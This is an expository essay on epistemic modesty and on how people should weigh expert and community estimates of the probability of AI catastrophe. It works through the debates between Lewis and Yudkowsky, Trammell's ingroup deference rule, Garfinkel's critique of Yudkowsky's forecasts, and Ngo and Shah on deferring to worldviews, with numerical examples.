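Yudkowsky made the opposing case in late 2017 in his short book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which includes the chapter "Against Modest Epistemology." He objects that modesty makes people ignore evidence about themselves. A modest person, he says, notices that cranks also think they reason well, so she puts herself in the class of "people who think they reason well" and assumes she is as reliable as its average member. He argues that by the same rule, if a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake happen in dreams, a person who is wide awake should be only 67% sure of it. The rule must be wrong, because a waking person has plenty of evidence that a dreamer lacks, even though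 the dreamer would claim to have it.

This argument works against a cruder rule than the one Lewis defends. Lewis lets training, knowledge and past accuracy count, as long as Oliver could see them too. He only forbids Adam from giving his own view extra weight because it is his.

Yudkowsky's other example is harder to answer. Most people believe in God, so a modest person apparently should as well. When he put this to someone who held a modest view, they replied "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say the same about the interpretations of quantum mechanics he rejects. Lewis does estimate the probability that God exists, at about 10%. To reach it, he discounts the worldwide majority because believers mostly didn't form the belief independently, and discounts philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. The discounts are sensible, but he chose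 them himself, and he admits that such choices leave plenty of room to fudge the answer.

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* also argues that experts can be expected to fail in particular places, because competent people often produce bad results when their institutions reward something else. He relied on the economist Scott Sumner's arguments, rather than inventing his own, when he judged the Bank of Japan's monetary policy mistaken. He compares this to a 50-kilometre race, where guessing which of four runners will win is much easier than winning. Similarly, someone forming a p(doom) can look for the camp that argues best without doing original research on AI. Lewis was unimpressed by the Bank of Japan example, partly because Sumner was already a recognised authority.

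Yudkowsky accepts deference in some cases. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs for local discussion groups, while his colleague Anna Salamon argued for improvising one and seeing what happened. His lesson failed, and afterwards he was much slower to disagree with her, especially when she had heard his reasons and still disagreed. He deferred because of what he had observed about Salamon, and he wants people to keep checking how reliable they and particular experts are. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's last chapter, he calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who use either one to fix a real problem tend to overcorrect.

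A failed lesson can show that Salamon has good judgement about teaching, but no such event has shown who has good judgement about human extinction. People disagree, for instance, about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's past predictions.

### Judging people by their reasons

John Halstead, a researcher in effective altruism, took a position between these two. He agreed that people should give expert opinion a lot of weight, but objected to a rule he found in strong versions of modesty, that a person must choose her experts before looking at what they say about the question and can't drop one afterwards because his argument looks bad.

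In Halstead's example, Geoff and Hilda seem equally good judges of medicine until Geoff starts using homeopathic arguments about sleeping pills. Everyone agrees that if Geoff had used such arguments about other drugs, a listener could have ruled him out from the start. Halstead sees no reason to treat Geoff's arguments about sleeping pills differently.

A critic who favors epistemic modesty might object that the listener is giving her own beliefs extra weight. Halstead replies that the listener demotes Geoff because his reasoning *is* bad, not because she believes it is, and that if she turned out to be wrong about homeopathy, she would agree that she shouldn't have demoted him. The critic might also object that a crank could use the same rule to dismiss every economist. Halstead answers that the crank's problem is poor reasoning about economics, which no rule about deference will fix.

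These replies work well for homeopathy, where nearly everyone competent agrees on what bad reasoning looks like. On AI risk, competent people disagree about what counts as bad reasoning. Some would demote anyone who says that people can always switch off a dangerous AI, and others would demote anyone who uses the counting argument for scheming. Suppose five experts say 1% and use one kind of argument, and five say 30% and use the other. A listener who weights all ten equally gets an average of 15.5%. She gets 30% if she finds the first argument hopeless, and 1% if she finds the second hopeless. Under Halstead's rule, she then ends up with roughly the opinion she started with, which may be right, but the experts who agree with her have added little.

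The rule is more useful for narrower mistakes. If someone's low estimate depends on misreading the question or not knowing about an experiment, people on both sides can usually see the mistake and discount the estimate because of it.

### Modesty applied to itself

Lewis himself says that only a minority of epistemologists accept views like his. So a modest person who defers to experts on how to handle disagreement should apparently become less modest. *Disagreement* (Frances and Matheson 2018) lists this self-defeat among the main problems for the equal weight view.

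Lewis gives two defences, which he calls incomplete. First, his opponents may only mean that people are within their rights to stand firm, which is compatible with modest people being more accurate. Second, many theories behave strangely when applied to themselves, so he proposes being modest about everything except modesty. Elga gave an independent reason for this kind of exemption in 2010. He compared a method for forming beliefs to a consumer magazine that also rates other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but tells its readers to follow a rival that recommends another, its advice contradicts itself. To avoid this, any method that gives advice about methods has to recommend itself. That makes the exemption less arbitrary, though a steadfast method could claim it as well.

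*Epistemic modesty*, a blog post written within days of Lewis's essay, describes a different regress. Suppose someone's way of reasoning might be flawed, so she becomes a little less confident in all her beliefs. But her corrected way of reasoning might also be flawed, so she corrects it again, and so on until she believes very little. The post considers a few ways to stop this, such as assuming that each correction is smaller than the last, but finds none that clearly works.

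The regress can raise a low p(doom) as well as lower a high one. If each correction moves a credence a tenth of the way toward 50%, then after 20 corrections someone who began at 95% is at about 55%, and someone who began at 5% is at about 45%. Self-doubt has made the second person's estimate about nine times as high, although she has learned nothing about AI. Becoming less confident only means moving toward 50% if 50% is where an ignorant person should start, and nobody has shown that for AI catastrophe.

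### If everyone is modest

A community in which everyone defers would never learn anything, because nobody would study the question. To avoid this, Lewis proposes that people develop their own views and argue for them, but not bet on them. He quotes Sumner, who thinks economists like himself should search for the truth independently of the consensus, but that a dictator should carry out the consensus policy, even if the dictator is Sumner.

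A commenter on Lewis's essay reported simulations of how deference affects a group's accuracy. Simulated people took turns estimating a cow's weight, each mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. An individual's guess was most accurate when about 78% of it came from the crowd. But the more people deferred, the longer the crowd took to reach the right weight, and beyond 78% this delay began to cancel out the benefit to the individual. The commenter hadn't published the simulations and said the results depend on the assumptions, one of which is that people's own observations are right on average. The simulations still illustrate how deferring can make individuals more accurate while slowing the group's progress toward the right answer.

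A commenter on a later essay about deference raised another objection, that averaged credences lead to bad decisions because the chance of success and the value of success are often correlated. Suppose a funder trusts two advisers equally. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and thinks a research programme would remove a hundredth of it. The other puts the risk at 1% and thinks the programme would remove a fifth. If she averages the risks and the effects separately, she expects the programme to cut the risk by 2.2 percentage points (20.5% × 10.5%). But the first adviser expects a cut of 0.4 points and the second a cut of 0.2, so she should use 0.3. The mistake makes the programme look about seven times as good as it is. She can avoid it and still defer to both advisers by calculating the cut each one expects before averaging.

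Lewis also thought that the effective altruist and rationalist communities deferred to the wrong people. He wrote that members dismissed outside experts too easily, while their agreement with a few "thought leaders" of their own approached "fawning obeisance". This was his impression in 2017 of the communities' opinions in general, and he deliberately gave no examples. If it also applies to p(doom), his remedy would have members defer more to people outside the community and less to people inside it.

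### Which experts

A modest person who wants a p(doom) has to decide whose. Surveys already described give her very different answers:

| Whom she follows | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% |
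| Safety summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The highest median is about 66 times the lowest. Different wording explains only part of the gap. If AI takeovers lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, as Greenblatt estimated, the superforecasters' extinction figure would correspond to a 1.5% chance of takeover, still far below 25%. The superforecasters also answered before the release of ChatGPT, and some may have changed their minds since.

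She could combine the groups' estimates, but the result depends on the method. A plain average of the medians for superforecasters, machine-learning researchers and summit attendees is about 10%, while averaging their log odds gives about 4%. If she weights every person equally instead of every group, the thousands of machine-learning researchers outweigh the others and the result is near 5%.

In a public conversation, Lewis and Habryka (2018) discussed how to choose experts. Lewis would usually start with people who study the subject. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put more weight on general skill at reasoning. Habryka said he would be torn between a good physicist and a superforecaster given a week to investigate whether cold fusion is possible, while Lewis leaned more toward the physicist. Both accepted that one should trust forecasters with a better record over experts with higher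 status.

On AI catastrophe, no group has all the qualities one would want in an expert to defer to. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but most of them don't study catastrophe or practise forecasting. Halstead once treated them as the experts on timelines but later doubted this, because they had shown they were good at AI research, not at predicting long-term trends. Superforecasters have excellent records, but only on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Safety researchers have thought about the question most, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried.

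Lewis uses a historical case to show why the most obvious experts can be the wrong ones. In the early 1940s, most explosives specialists would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have said it was possible. The question seemed to be about explosives but was really about physics. Safety researchers may think they are like the physicists, since they claim that future AI will differ in kind from the systems most researchers work on, but cranks with no evidence could claim the same.

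Lewis suggests watching what happens when the groups talk. If explosives experts became convinced after meeting the physicists, and the physicists never came away doubting, an outsider could tell whom to follow without understanding either subject. The closest thing to this test for p(doom) is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, in which neither the worried participants nor the sceptics changed their views much, so the result is inconclusive. Hinton and Bengio did become much more worried around 2023, but a count of famous converts should also include people who became less worried, who attract less attention.

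A modest person could also split the question up, using her own judgement to decide which parts matter and then asking a suitable group about each one. Lewis describes astronomers who rejected space travel. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it would take, but they knew little about whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it. For Carlsmith's six premises, a modest person might ask economists about the incentives to build powerful AI and forecasters about when it will become possible. She would still have to choose between safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers on how hard it is to build systems that won't seek power, which is the premise they disagree about most.

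This freedom in weighting experts makes it easy to reach the answer one wanted. Lewis said in the 2018 conversation that people can "gerrymander" their experts by giving some of them slightly more weight until the total looks right. Someone who finds 25% plausible will notice that machine-learning researchers haven't studied the arguments, while someone who finds 0.4% plausible will notice that safety researchers selected themselves. Both criticisms are true. To guard against this, one could write down whom to trust, and why, before seeing any estimates, but most people who care about p(doom) have already seen some.

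When no one can tell which camp has the better judges, Lewis would have people place little confidence in any answer. For p(doom), that probably means holding a wide range and treating any single figure, including a compromise such as 10%, as a convenience. His argument for modesty still holds, but people can no longer get a specific estimate by deferring to the best judges.

### Aumann's theorem

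Public disagreement about p(doom) is more puzzling than it looks. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities and update perfectly on evidence can't disagree if these facts and their current credences are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. This holds even if they share none of their evidence with each other.

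Lewis retells an example from the programmer Hal Finney that shows how that can work. Someone flips two coins out of sight, then tells Ann how the first landed and Bob how the second landed. Both landed heads. Ann and Bob each announce a 50% chance that both coins are heads. Ann then knows that Bob's coin landed heads, because he would have said 0% if it had landed tails. Bob works out the same about hers, and both move to 100%.

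Ann and Bob agreed at 50% and then both moved far from it, because each could work out what the other must have seen. So the theorem doesn't imply that people should average their estimates. Averaging is a rule of thumb for people who can't work out what others have seen, and Lewis concedes that it isn't strictly correct.

When people knowingly disagree, at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail. They may have started from different probabilities, or one of them may reason badly or suspect the other of reasoning badly. Trammell applied this to Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg. People sometimes dismiss Zuckerberg's lack of concern about AI because he hasn't studied the arguments, but he knows that Yudkowsky has studied them for decades. If he thought Yudkowsky was simply better informed, he would move toward Yudkowsky's view without reading the arguments himself. He doesn't, which suggests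 he thinks Yudkowsky's worry comes from unusual starting probabilities or poor reasoning, and he may have grounds for that.

### Trammell's rule for one's own community

Trammell used this in *Ingroup Deference* to work out when effective altruists should give their own community extra weight. They should move toward one of the community's unusual beliefs if the community began with ordinary views and then learned something, and away from it if the community held the belief from the start. The test is whether learning explains more of the belief than outsiders would guess, because outsiders have already allowed for what they can see.

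He illustrates it with a population that is half sceptics, who start with a 1 in 3 credence in some event, and half enthusiasts, who start at 1 in 2. Ann does some research. Everyone knows the research had a 10% chance of justifying a rise in credence of a sixth (about 17 percentage points), a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. Afterwards, Ann's credence is 50%.

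She may be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so a listener who knows only her figure should raise his own credence by a ninth of a sixth, or about two percentage points. Someone who has known Ann for years can do better:

| What the listener knows | Sceptical listener ends at | Enthusiastic listener ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Only that Ann is at 50% | 35% | 52% |
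| Ann started as a sceptic and found something | 50% | 67% |
| Ann started as an enthusiast and found nothing | 33% | 50% |

A friend who knows that Ann was a sceptic can reasonably be more convinced than everybody else without claiming to be cleverer. He isn't relying on loyalty to Ann, and the same knowledge could have led him to ignore her.

Trammell applied the rule to several of the community's beliefs. He would give its members significantly more weight than other people on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because many of them, including him, seem to have started with ordinary views and changed their minds through research. He would give them less weight on polyamory, which he thinks is common among them because of the kind of people who join. He would give them only slightly more weight on existential risk from AI, because many early members were worried before anyone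 had done much research, and later on worried people were more likely to stay than unconvinced ones. He still thinks slightly more of the worry came from learning than a sceptical outsider would assume.

It's unclear how much "slightly more" would change anyone's p(doom). Suppose the community says 25%, everyone else says 5%, and "slightly more" means giving the community a weight of 1.2 instead of 1. If the weight applies to each member and outsiders outnumber the community 50 to 1, the combined estimate rises from 5.4% to 5.5%. If the community and outsiders instead count as one group each, it rises from 15% to 15.9%. In this example, choosing whether to count people or groups changes the estimate far more than Trammell's adjustment does.

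Trammell's rule also depends on knowing what views people started with, which is clearer in some cases than in others. Hinton spent decades building neural networks before he became alarmed, so his worry looks like something he learned. Yudkowsky is harder to classify. He expected superintelligence long before most people took it seriously, which counts as an unusual starting point. But he originally wanted to build it as soon as possible, and decided only later that it would probably be lethal. Under the rule, a listener might discount his early certainty that superintelligence was coming and give more credit to his conclusion that it would be dangerous.

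Selection can fool someone who applies the rule carefully. In the earlier example, 1,000 people heard three worthless arguments, and the 125 who stayed had all gone from 5% to 59%. Each of them would truthfully say that they began with an ordinary view and changed their mind after hearing the arguments. A listener who asked only them would move a long way toward 59%, when he should have stayed at 5%. To apply the rule properly, he would also need to ask the 875 who left, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who looked into AI risk and lost interest.

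One commenter thought that effective altruists' unusual starting point could deserve credit. They have always been open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and more of these have been coming true, so perhaps their instincts were good. Trammell answered that outsiders can see this record too. If they have seen it and still aren't persuaded, an insider needs some further reason to weigh it more heavily than they do.

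The same reply may weaken his case for giving the community extra weight on AI risk. An insider has an advantage only while it is too much trouble for outsiders to find out how the community came to its beliefs. That was plausible when few outsiders cared. By September 2026 journalists were publishing lists of p(doom) estimates and asking where they came from, and governments and investors had strong reasons to find out. If outsiders look closely at how the community became worried and remain unconvinced, their disagreement counts for more than it did before they looked.

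## Whom to defer to, and on what

Trammell's rule depends on how people formed their unusual beliefs, and in 2022 members of the safety community argued about how much to trust Yudkowsky's. In April he published the essay "Death with Dignity", in which he treated extinction from misaligned AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel responded in June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The dispute was about p(doom), but much of Garfinkel's evidence concerned older forecasts of when new technologies would arrive.

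Garfinkel thought misaligned AI deserved very serious attention, and he put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe this century in the low to middle single digits of percent. He objected only to giving Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a lot of time on the question. He suggested that a newcomer who wants to defer would do better to follow the average view among such people, though he warned that this group may itself lean toward worry. He noted that Yudkowsky hadn't asked for deference and had often warned against it.

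He wrote the post because he thought many people, especially newcomers, were more frightened than they needed to be. He argued that if the community's p(doom) is too high, funders may neglect other dangers, members may become anxious and isolated, and outsiders may think the community is a cult.

### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

The oldest of Garfinkel's six examples dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010", and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first hoped to build a superintelligence in time to prevent the disaster.

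In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to produce an AI more capable than people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute also started work on Flare, a programming language that its developers expected to use for problems nobody could realistically solve in any other language. In 2005 he still seemed to think that a handful of brilliant people could build AGI using his theory.

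The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little computing power has a few deep insights and writes a program that improves its own code and soon takes over the world. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more. Garfinkel judged that events over the following decade had supported Hanson's view. However, Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end.

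Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had found it plausible for economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. That seems too harsh, because a footnote to the post quotes Yudkowsky telling Hanson that the figure "doesn't sound right" except for the tail end of the process, after some years of slower progress. Garfinkel replies that the forecast remains extreme even at ten orders of magnitude with a delay.

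Garfinkel's next two examples are about arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the risk at around 50% in the early 2010s, when his case relied on a very sudden takeoff. Many researchers no longer find the arguments for such a takeoff convincing. In 2016 Yudkowsky gave prominence to "coherence arguments", the arguments from theorems about rational choice that a capable AI will behave as if it were maximising some quantity. Garfinkel agrees with critics who think the theorems imply little or nothing about how real systems will behave. Finally, he complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account and writes as if it were very good.

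Only the first two forecasts had clearly failed, and both were about when a technology would arrive. They bear most directly on Yudkowsky's timelines, though they also show that he was very confident, as a young man, that catastrophe was imminent. The examples about arguments count against him only if the reader already agrees with Garfinkel about those arguments. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the list, that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something in the post.

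The list also doesn't compare Yudkowsky with anyone else. Someone deciding whether he deserves more weight than Christiano needs to know how many bold forecasts Christiano has made and how often Christiano has been wrong.

### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

Garfinkel thought that deference to Yudkowsky was already shaping people's beliefs, "either directly or through deference cascades". His main evidence, given in a comment after the discussion, was the big reaction to "Death with Dignity", which he said contained no significant new arguments. He couldn't imagine a similar essay by anybody else having nearly as large an effect, so he concluded that people must have been responding to what Yudkowsky believed.

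This is plausible and fits the definition of deference. Suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky's p(doom) a weight of 20% and thinks it is still around 50%, as it was in the early 2010s. When she learns that it has risen to 99%, her own estimate goes up by almost ten percentage points, though she has heard no new argument. She may be right to update if she thinks he had good reasons that he left out of the essay.

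But a big reaction doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their p(doom). Some readers may have been upset to see a serious worry they already had stated openly. Others may have been arguing about whether despair is a sensible basis for planning. Garfinkel offered no figures, and nobody seems to have surveyed the community's p(doom) in the weeks before and after the essay.

Yudkowsky happened to allow a better test by stating his conclusion in April and publishing "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which set out his reasons at length, by June. If people's estimates had jumped in April and hardly moved in June, his conclusion would have influenced them more than his arguments did. The test would have required dated estimates from the same people throughout that spring. Even then, those who deferred in April might already have raised their estimates so far that even good arguments would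 not have moved them in June.

### What Garfinkel conceded and what he kept

In the same long comment, Garfinkel listed his post's faults. He had claimed that Yudkowsky's bad forecasts at least cancel out Yudkowsky's two obvious advantages, having probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone else and having developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel agreed that he had hardly defended this claim. He said he should either have argued for it or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

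He also thought he should have explained where the examples came from. A few years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and came away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. The examples were the ones that came to mind when he was writing. He would have made it clearer that he was objecting to high confidence in sudden takeoff, which nobody could justify in the 2000s, whether or not the idea turns out to be right. And he might have dropped the coherence arguments, because Shah and Oliver Habryka had pointed out a more charitable reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

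Garfinkel stood by the rest. Someone had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay that almost anyone might have written. Garfinkel replied that very few people of high-school age conclude that a technology will kill everyone within about a decade and found an organisation to stop it. He also thought the forecast closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

### Early insight and accurate probabilities

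Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people gave Yudkowsky too much weight, but he downvoted the post. In the comments, he argued that a mixed track record is "the price of entry" for anyone who does original work on a new subject, and that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims. He also thought that hindsight makes the early arguments about AI risk look easier to invent than they were, so most effective altruists should give Yudkowsky's views more weight if they defer at all carefully. He thought deference on such questions was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact credences mattered much less.

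Garfinkel replied that Ngo had conflated two questions. Yudkowsky may be an unusually original thinker, but that doesn't make his probabilities unusually accurate. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some may have adopted them early because they were overconfident. People who accept a theory later have at least shown that they can change their minds, as Karnofsky did after publicly dismissing AI risk. Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal.

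Ngo also pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and considered this much better evidence about him than anything on Garfinkel's list. It's only good evidence if they moved because of the arguments or events. If many of them moved because Yudkowsky was so sure, counting their agreement in his favour mostly counts his own opinion twice.

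Garfinkel made a similar point by imagining that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had put his ideas into his readers' heads instead. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his beliefs would have been exactly as reliable as they are now.

Ngo's best argument is that Yudkowsky may be stating his independent impression in public while others state their all-things-considered credences, which will usually look better calibrated. For the researcher whose independent impression was 30% but who answered 15%, a squared-error score would penalise the 30% four times as heavily as the 15% if no catastrophe happened, even though both numbers came from the same grasp of the subject.

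Choosing experts by calibration therefore favours those who defer. People would then defer to others who were also deferring, and the few who had worked something out for themselves would lose influence. Ngo is right that this could happen, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's 99% estimate is accurate. Someone who only wants to know how likely catastrophe is may still do better to defer to the people who defer.

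### Twice as likely to die, or 5,000 times less likely to live

Shah objected that Ngo's view suited researchers, who need ideas, better than people who have to make decisions now. For example, a funder must decide whether to move nearly all of her biosecurity money to AI, and community organisers must decide what newcomers should read.

Ngo thought few such decisions depend on exact credences. If Yudkowsky's probabilities on his biggest claims are twice as high as they should be, his forecasting record is terrible, but a factor of two in a grant's cost-effectiveness is small compared with the other uncertainties about AI and will rarely change the decision to fund it.

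Shah answered with the biosecurity case, in which preventing a pandemic that would end humanity is only useful in the long run if AI doesn't end it anyway. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put doom at about 99.99%, which would leave one chance in 10,000 that the biosecurity work mattered. Shah's own estimate was below 50%. A probability of 99.99% is only twice 50%, but it leaves a chance of survival 5,000 times smaller, and the funder's decision depends on that chance.

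That gap closes quickly if she defers only in part. Suppose she gives 30% weight to the 99.99% estimate and 70% to an estimate of 50%. She then puts the chance of survival at about 35%, so biosecurity keeps 70% of the value it would have if she ignored Yudkowsky. Here Ngo seems to be right. But partial deference shrinks disagreements in the other direction much less. If Yudkowsky thinks a project is a thousand times as valuable as other people do, giving his view 30% weight still leads her to value it about 300 times as highly as they do.

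Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence first and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight, whereas Garfinkel would give him the same weight as other knowledgeable people. These may sound like opposites. Suppose there are ten experts, Yudkowsky says 99%, and the other nine say 10%:

| What the listener does | Her p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Weights all ten equally | 18.9% |
| Gives Yudkowsky triple weight | 32.3% |
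| Halves his figure, then gives it triple weight | 19.9% |

With these numbers, Ngo's and Garfinkel's proposals differ by one percentage point. They would differ much more over whose ideas she reads and which projects she funds, which is what Ngo cared about.

The correction is also arbitrary. "Overconfident by a factor of two" could mean halving a 99.99% estimate of catastrophe, which gives about 50%, or halving its log odds, which gives about 99%. The chance of survival is about fifty times smaller in the second case.

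### Following people's advice

Ngo's exchange with Shah led him toward a different account of deference, in which people give weight to each other's advice instead of their probabilities. His example was an organisation devoted to helping Yudkowsky work more effectively. Ngo supposed that its value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims, which Yudkowsky would think 90% likely and Ngo 10%. If everyone else agrees with Ngo, ordinary deference leaves the chance at about 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's estimate to 45% and giving it a weight of 30% raises the chance to 20.5%. The dispute about how far to trust him therefore changes the organisation's value by only about a factor of two.

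Shah called Ngo's method a crazy way to compare charities. If supporters of deworming think their case is 70% likely to be right and critics think 50%, the ratio of 1.4 does not measure how much more good deworming does than handing out cash. Under Ngo's method, a 90% believer and a 10% sceptic could never differ by more than a factor of nine on any question.

Ngo answered that he wasn't trying to combine everyone's values into one estimate. Shah then restated the proposal as choosing a panel of people to defer to, giving each a weight, and spending resources on each person's recommendations in proportion to that weight. Ngo accepted the restatement with some changes. Shah agreed that the model was reasonable but thought the weights still mattered, because cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

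They then disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo wanted to judge people by how well their past advice would have worked. Someone might correctly predict that computing power would drive AI progress and also believe that nobody can change the future, in which case his forecasts are excellent and he has no useful advice. Shah agreed that good past advice would be the best sign if anyone could measure it. Both gave rough scores out of ten:

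| What to judge an expert by | Ease of checking (Shah) | Link to the value of future advice (Shah) | Link to the value of future advice (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 | 2, for calibration alone |
| Having a coherent worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How past advice would have turned out | 1 | 7 | no score |

The scores are intuitions, and on several of them neither man could have proved the other wrong. Their largest disagreement was about coherence. Ngo thought that the biggest successes come from strong, coherent views, and that checking such views against history quickly reveals the bad ones. Shah thought that most people anyone would consider deferring to are already coherent, and that several conflicting views are often consistent with history.

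Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* set out the finished proposal in July 2022. A worldview here can be a scientific theory, a moral outlook or one person's whole way of seeing a subject. When a person can't merge worldviews into one consistent picture, he suggests keeping them separate. The person makes a plan based on each worldview and then combines the plans, for instance by treating the worldviews as delegates in a parliament who can save their votes for the decisions they care about most.

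Suppose a funder has $10 million and gives 30% weight to Yudkowsky's worldview and 70% to one she finds more hopeful. If she merges their probabilities into a single p(doom), she spends the money on whatever looks best at that figure, which may be something neither side recommends. Under Ngo's proposal, she spends $3 million on what Yudkowsky's worldview favours and $7 million on the hopeful worldview's projects. Shah had suggested that Yudkowsky's worldview might favour, for example, paying the relevant people to spend a week studying the arguments. Ngo endorsed such spending as long as it would do little harm according to other worldviews.

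Ngo thinks splitting a budget between worldviews usually works because each worldview's share goes to its top-ranked projects first, so half a budget buys much more than half the value of a whole one. That is true of reading groups and research grants, but not of plans that only work if everyone follows them. Shah had raised one such case, whether people should try to create a culture of secrecy inside AI laboratories. If half of the researchers keep a discovery secret and the other half publish it, the secrecy achieves nothing.

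Another commenter in the exchange said that grant-makers in nuclear policy and AI alignment often choose between strategies that push the same thing in opposite directions. The effects of funding both may largely cancel out. Ngo thought that altruists should mostly avoid such contests and look for other work.

### $275 or $455

Ngo gave his clearest numerical example in a comment on Trammell's essay about deferring to one's own community. Suppose you think a new plan has a 90% chance of working and will earn $1,000 if it does. Experts think it has a 10% chance of working and will earn $100 if it does. You trust both views equally.

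If you average your estimates and the experts' for the probability and the payoff separately, you get a 50% chance of earning $550, or an expected value of $275. But the plan's expected value is $900 by your estimates and $10 by the experts', and those average to $455. Ngo concluded that people should very rarely use all-things-considered credences when making decisions. When he states one now, he warns that nobody should act on it.

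The arithmetic is right, but the 50% isn't what went wrong. Imagine 200 such plans, and suppose that your view is right about 100 of them and the experts are right about the other 100. Of the first hundred, 90 succeed and earn $1,000 each. Of the second hundred, 10 succeed and earn $100 each. Exactly half of the 200 plans succeed, so 50% was the correct chance of success. The successful plans earn $91,000 between them, an average of $910 each:

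| | Your view | Experts' view | Averaging each row | Correct mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Earnings if it succeeds | $1,000 | $100 | $550 | $910 |
| Expected value | $900 | $10 | $275 (50% × $550) | $455 |

The mistake is using $550 as the payoff. Most of the plans that succeed are ones you were right about, so a success will probably be worth what you expected. Someone who forms all-things-considered credences properly, by asking what the payoff would be *if the plan succeeded*, also gets $455. The missing $180 is the covariance between the chance of success and the payoff. Your estimates are 40 percentage points and $450 above the averages, and the experts' are below them by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.4 × $450.

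Multiplying the averages undervalues this plan, because the more hopeful view is more hopeful about both numbers. The same mistake made a research programme look seven times too good to the funder whose two advisers disagreed about AI risk and about the programme's effect on it, because the adviser who saw more risk expected less benefit from the programme.

Trammell made the general point in his reply that ordinary probabilities can handle cases where the chance of success depends on the value of success. Suppose you see the corner of something sticking out of the ground, which may be a treasure chest or a boulder. You may be more likely to dig it up if it's a chest, and digging is only worthwhile if it is. To estimate what digging is worth, you multiply the chance that it's a chest, the chance of digging it up *given that it's a chest*, and the value of the treasure. Trammell also thought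 that a deliberate error can be useful and still be an error. For example, overconfidence may help people who start companies.

Ngo had based his conclusion on a broader claim, that defying a consensus makes you more likely to be wrong but also makes being right more valuable, by roughly the same amount. Another commenter doubted this, giving the example of a pilot who invents a way of landing that 99% of pilots think unreasonable. The pilot gains little if he's right and may crash if he's wrong, and the method wouldn't become ten times as valuable if 99.9% of pilots objected.

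Ngo didn't accept that this settled the matter. He replied that modesty is an extreme form of scepticism, and that none of its defenders has given a principled account of when a person may act against what most of the eight billion people alive believe. This is a fair challenge to Lewis's position, but it's a different argument from the one about $275.

A weaker version of Ngo's case still holds. He thinks people who defer usually average estimates one at a time. If so, his warning is useful to them, even though the mathematics doesn't require them to give up credences. It applies especially to p(doom), because people exchange it as a single number. A colleague's "50%" doesn't show what the colleague believes about how much research helps, which the funder's two advisers also disagreed about.

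His other surviving arguments concern worldviews that can't be put into a common unit. One funder may measure progress in research results and another in changes to public opinion. If they also have different values, they have no agreed way to convert one's measure of good into the other's. Averaging expected values can also let a single worldview dominate the result. If someone you give a weight of 1% says that your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1 million, that person adds $9,000 to its expected value and outweighs everyone else. Dividing the budget limits that person to 1% of the money. Shah would call this a drawback, since it also limits someone who has correctly noticed that one project is a thousand times better than the rest.

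### Looking inside a worldview

A commenter on LessWrong liked the problem Ngo had posed but thought his solution went in "totally the wrong direction". The commenter wanted people to examine the reasoning behind each other's views. Averaging two people's credences skips that step, and so does Ngo's method, which uses their plans instead of their numbers.

The commenter argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things. Yudkowsky's may make no firm prediction about either X or Y, but it implies that nobody can have both, and that alignment would be easy only with both. That constraint is more useful than either his p(doom) or his advice. Another researcher may rely on a rule that some general method solves most problems, and expect it to solve alignment too.

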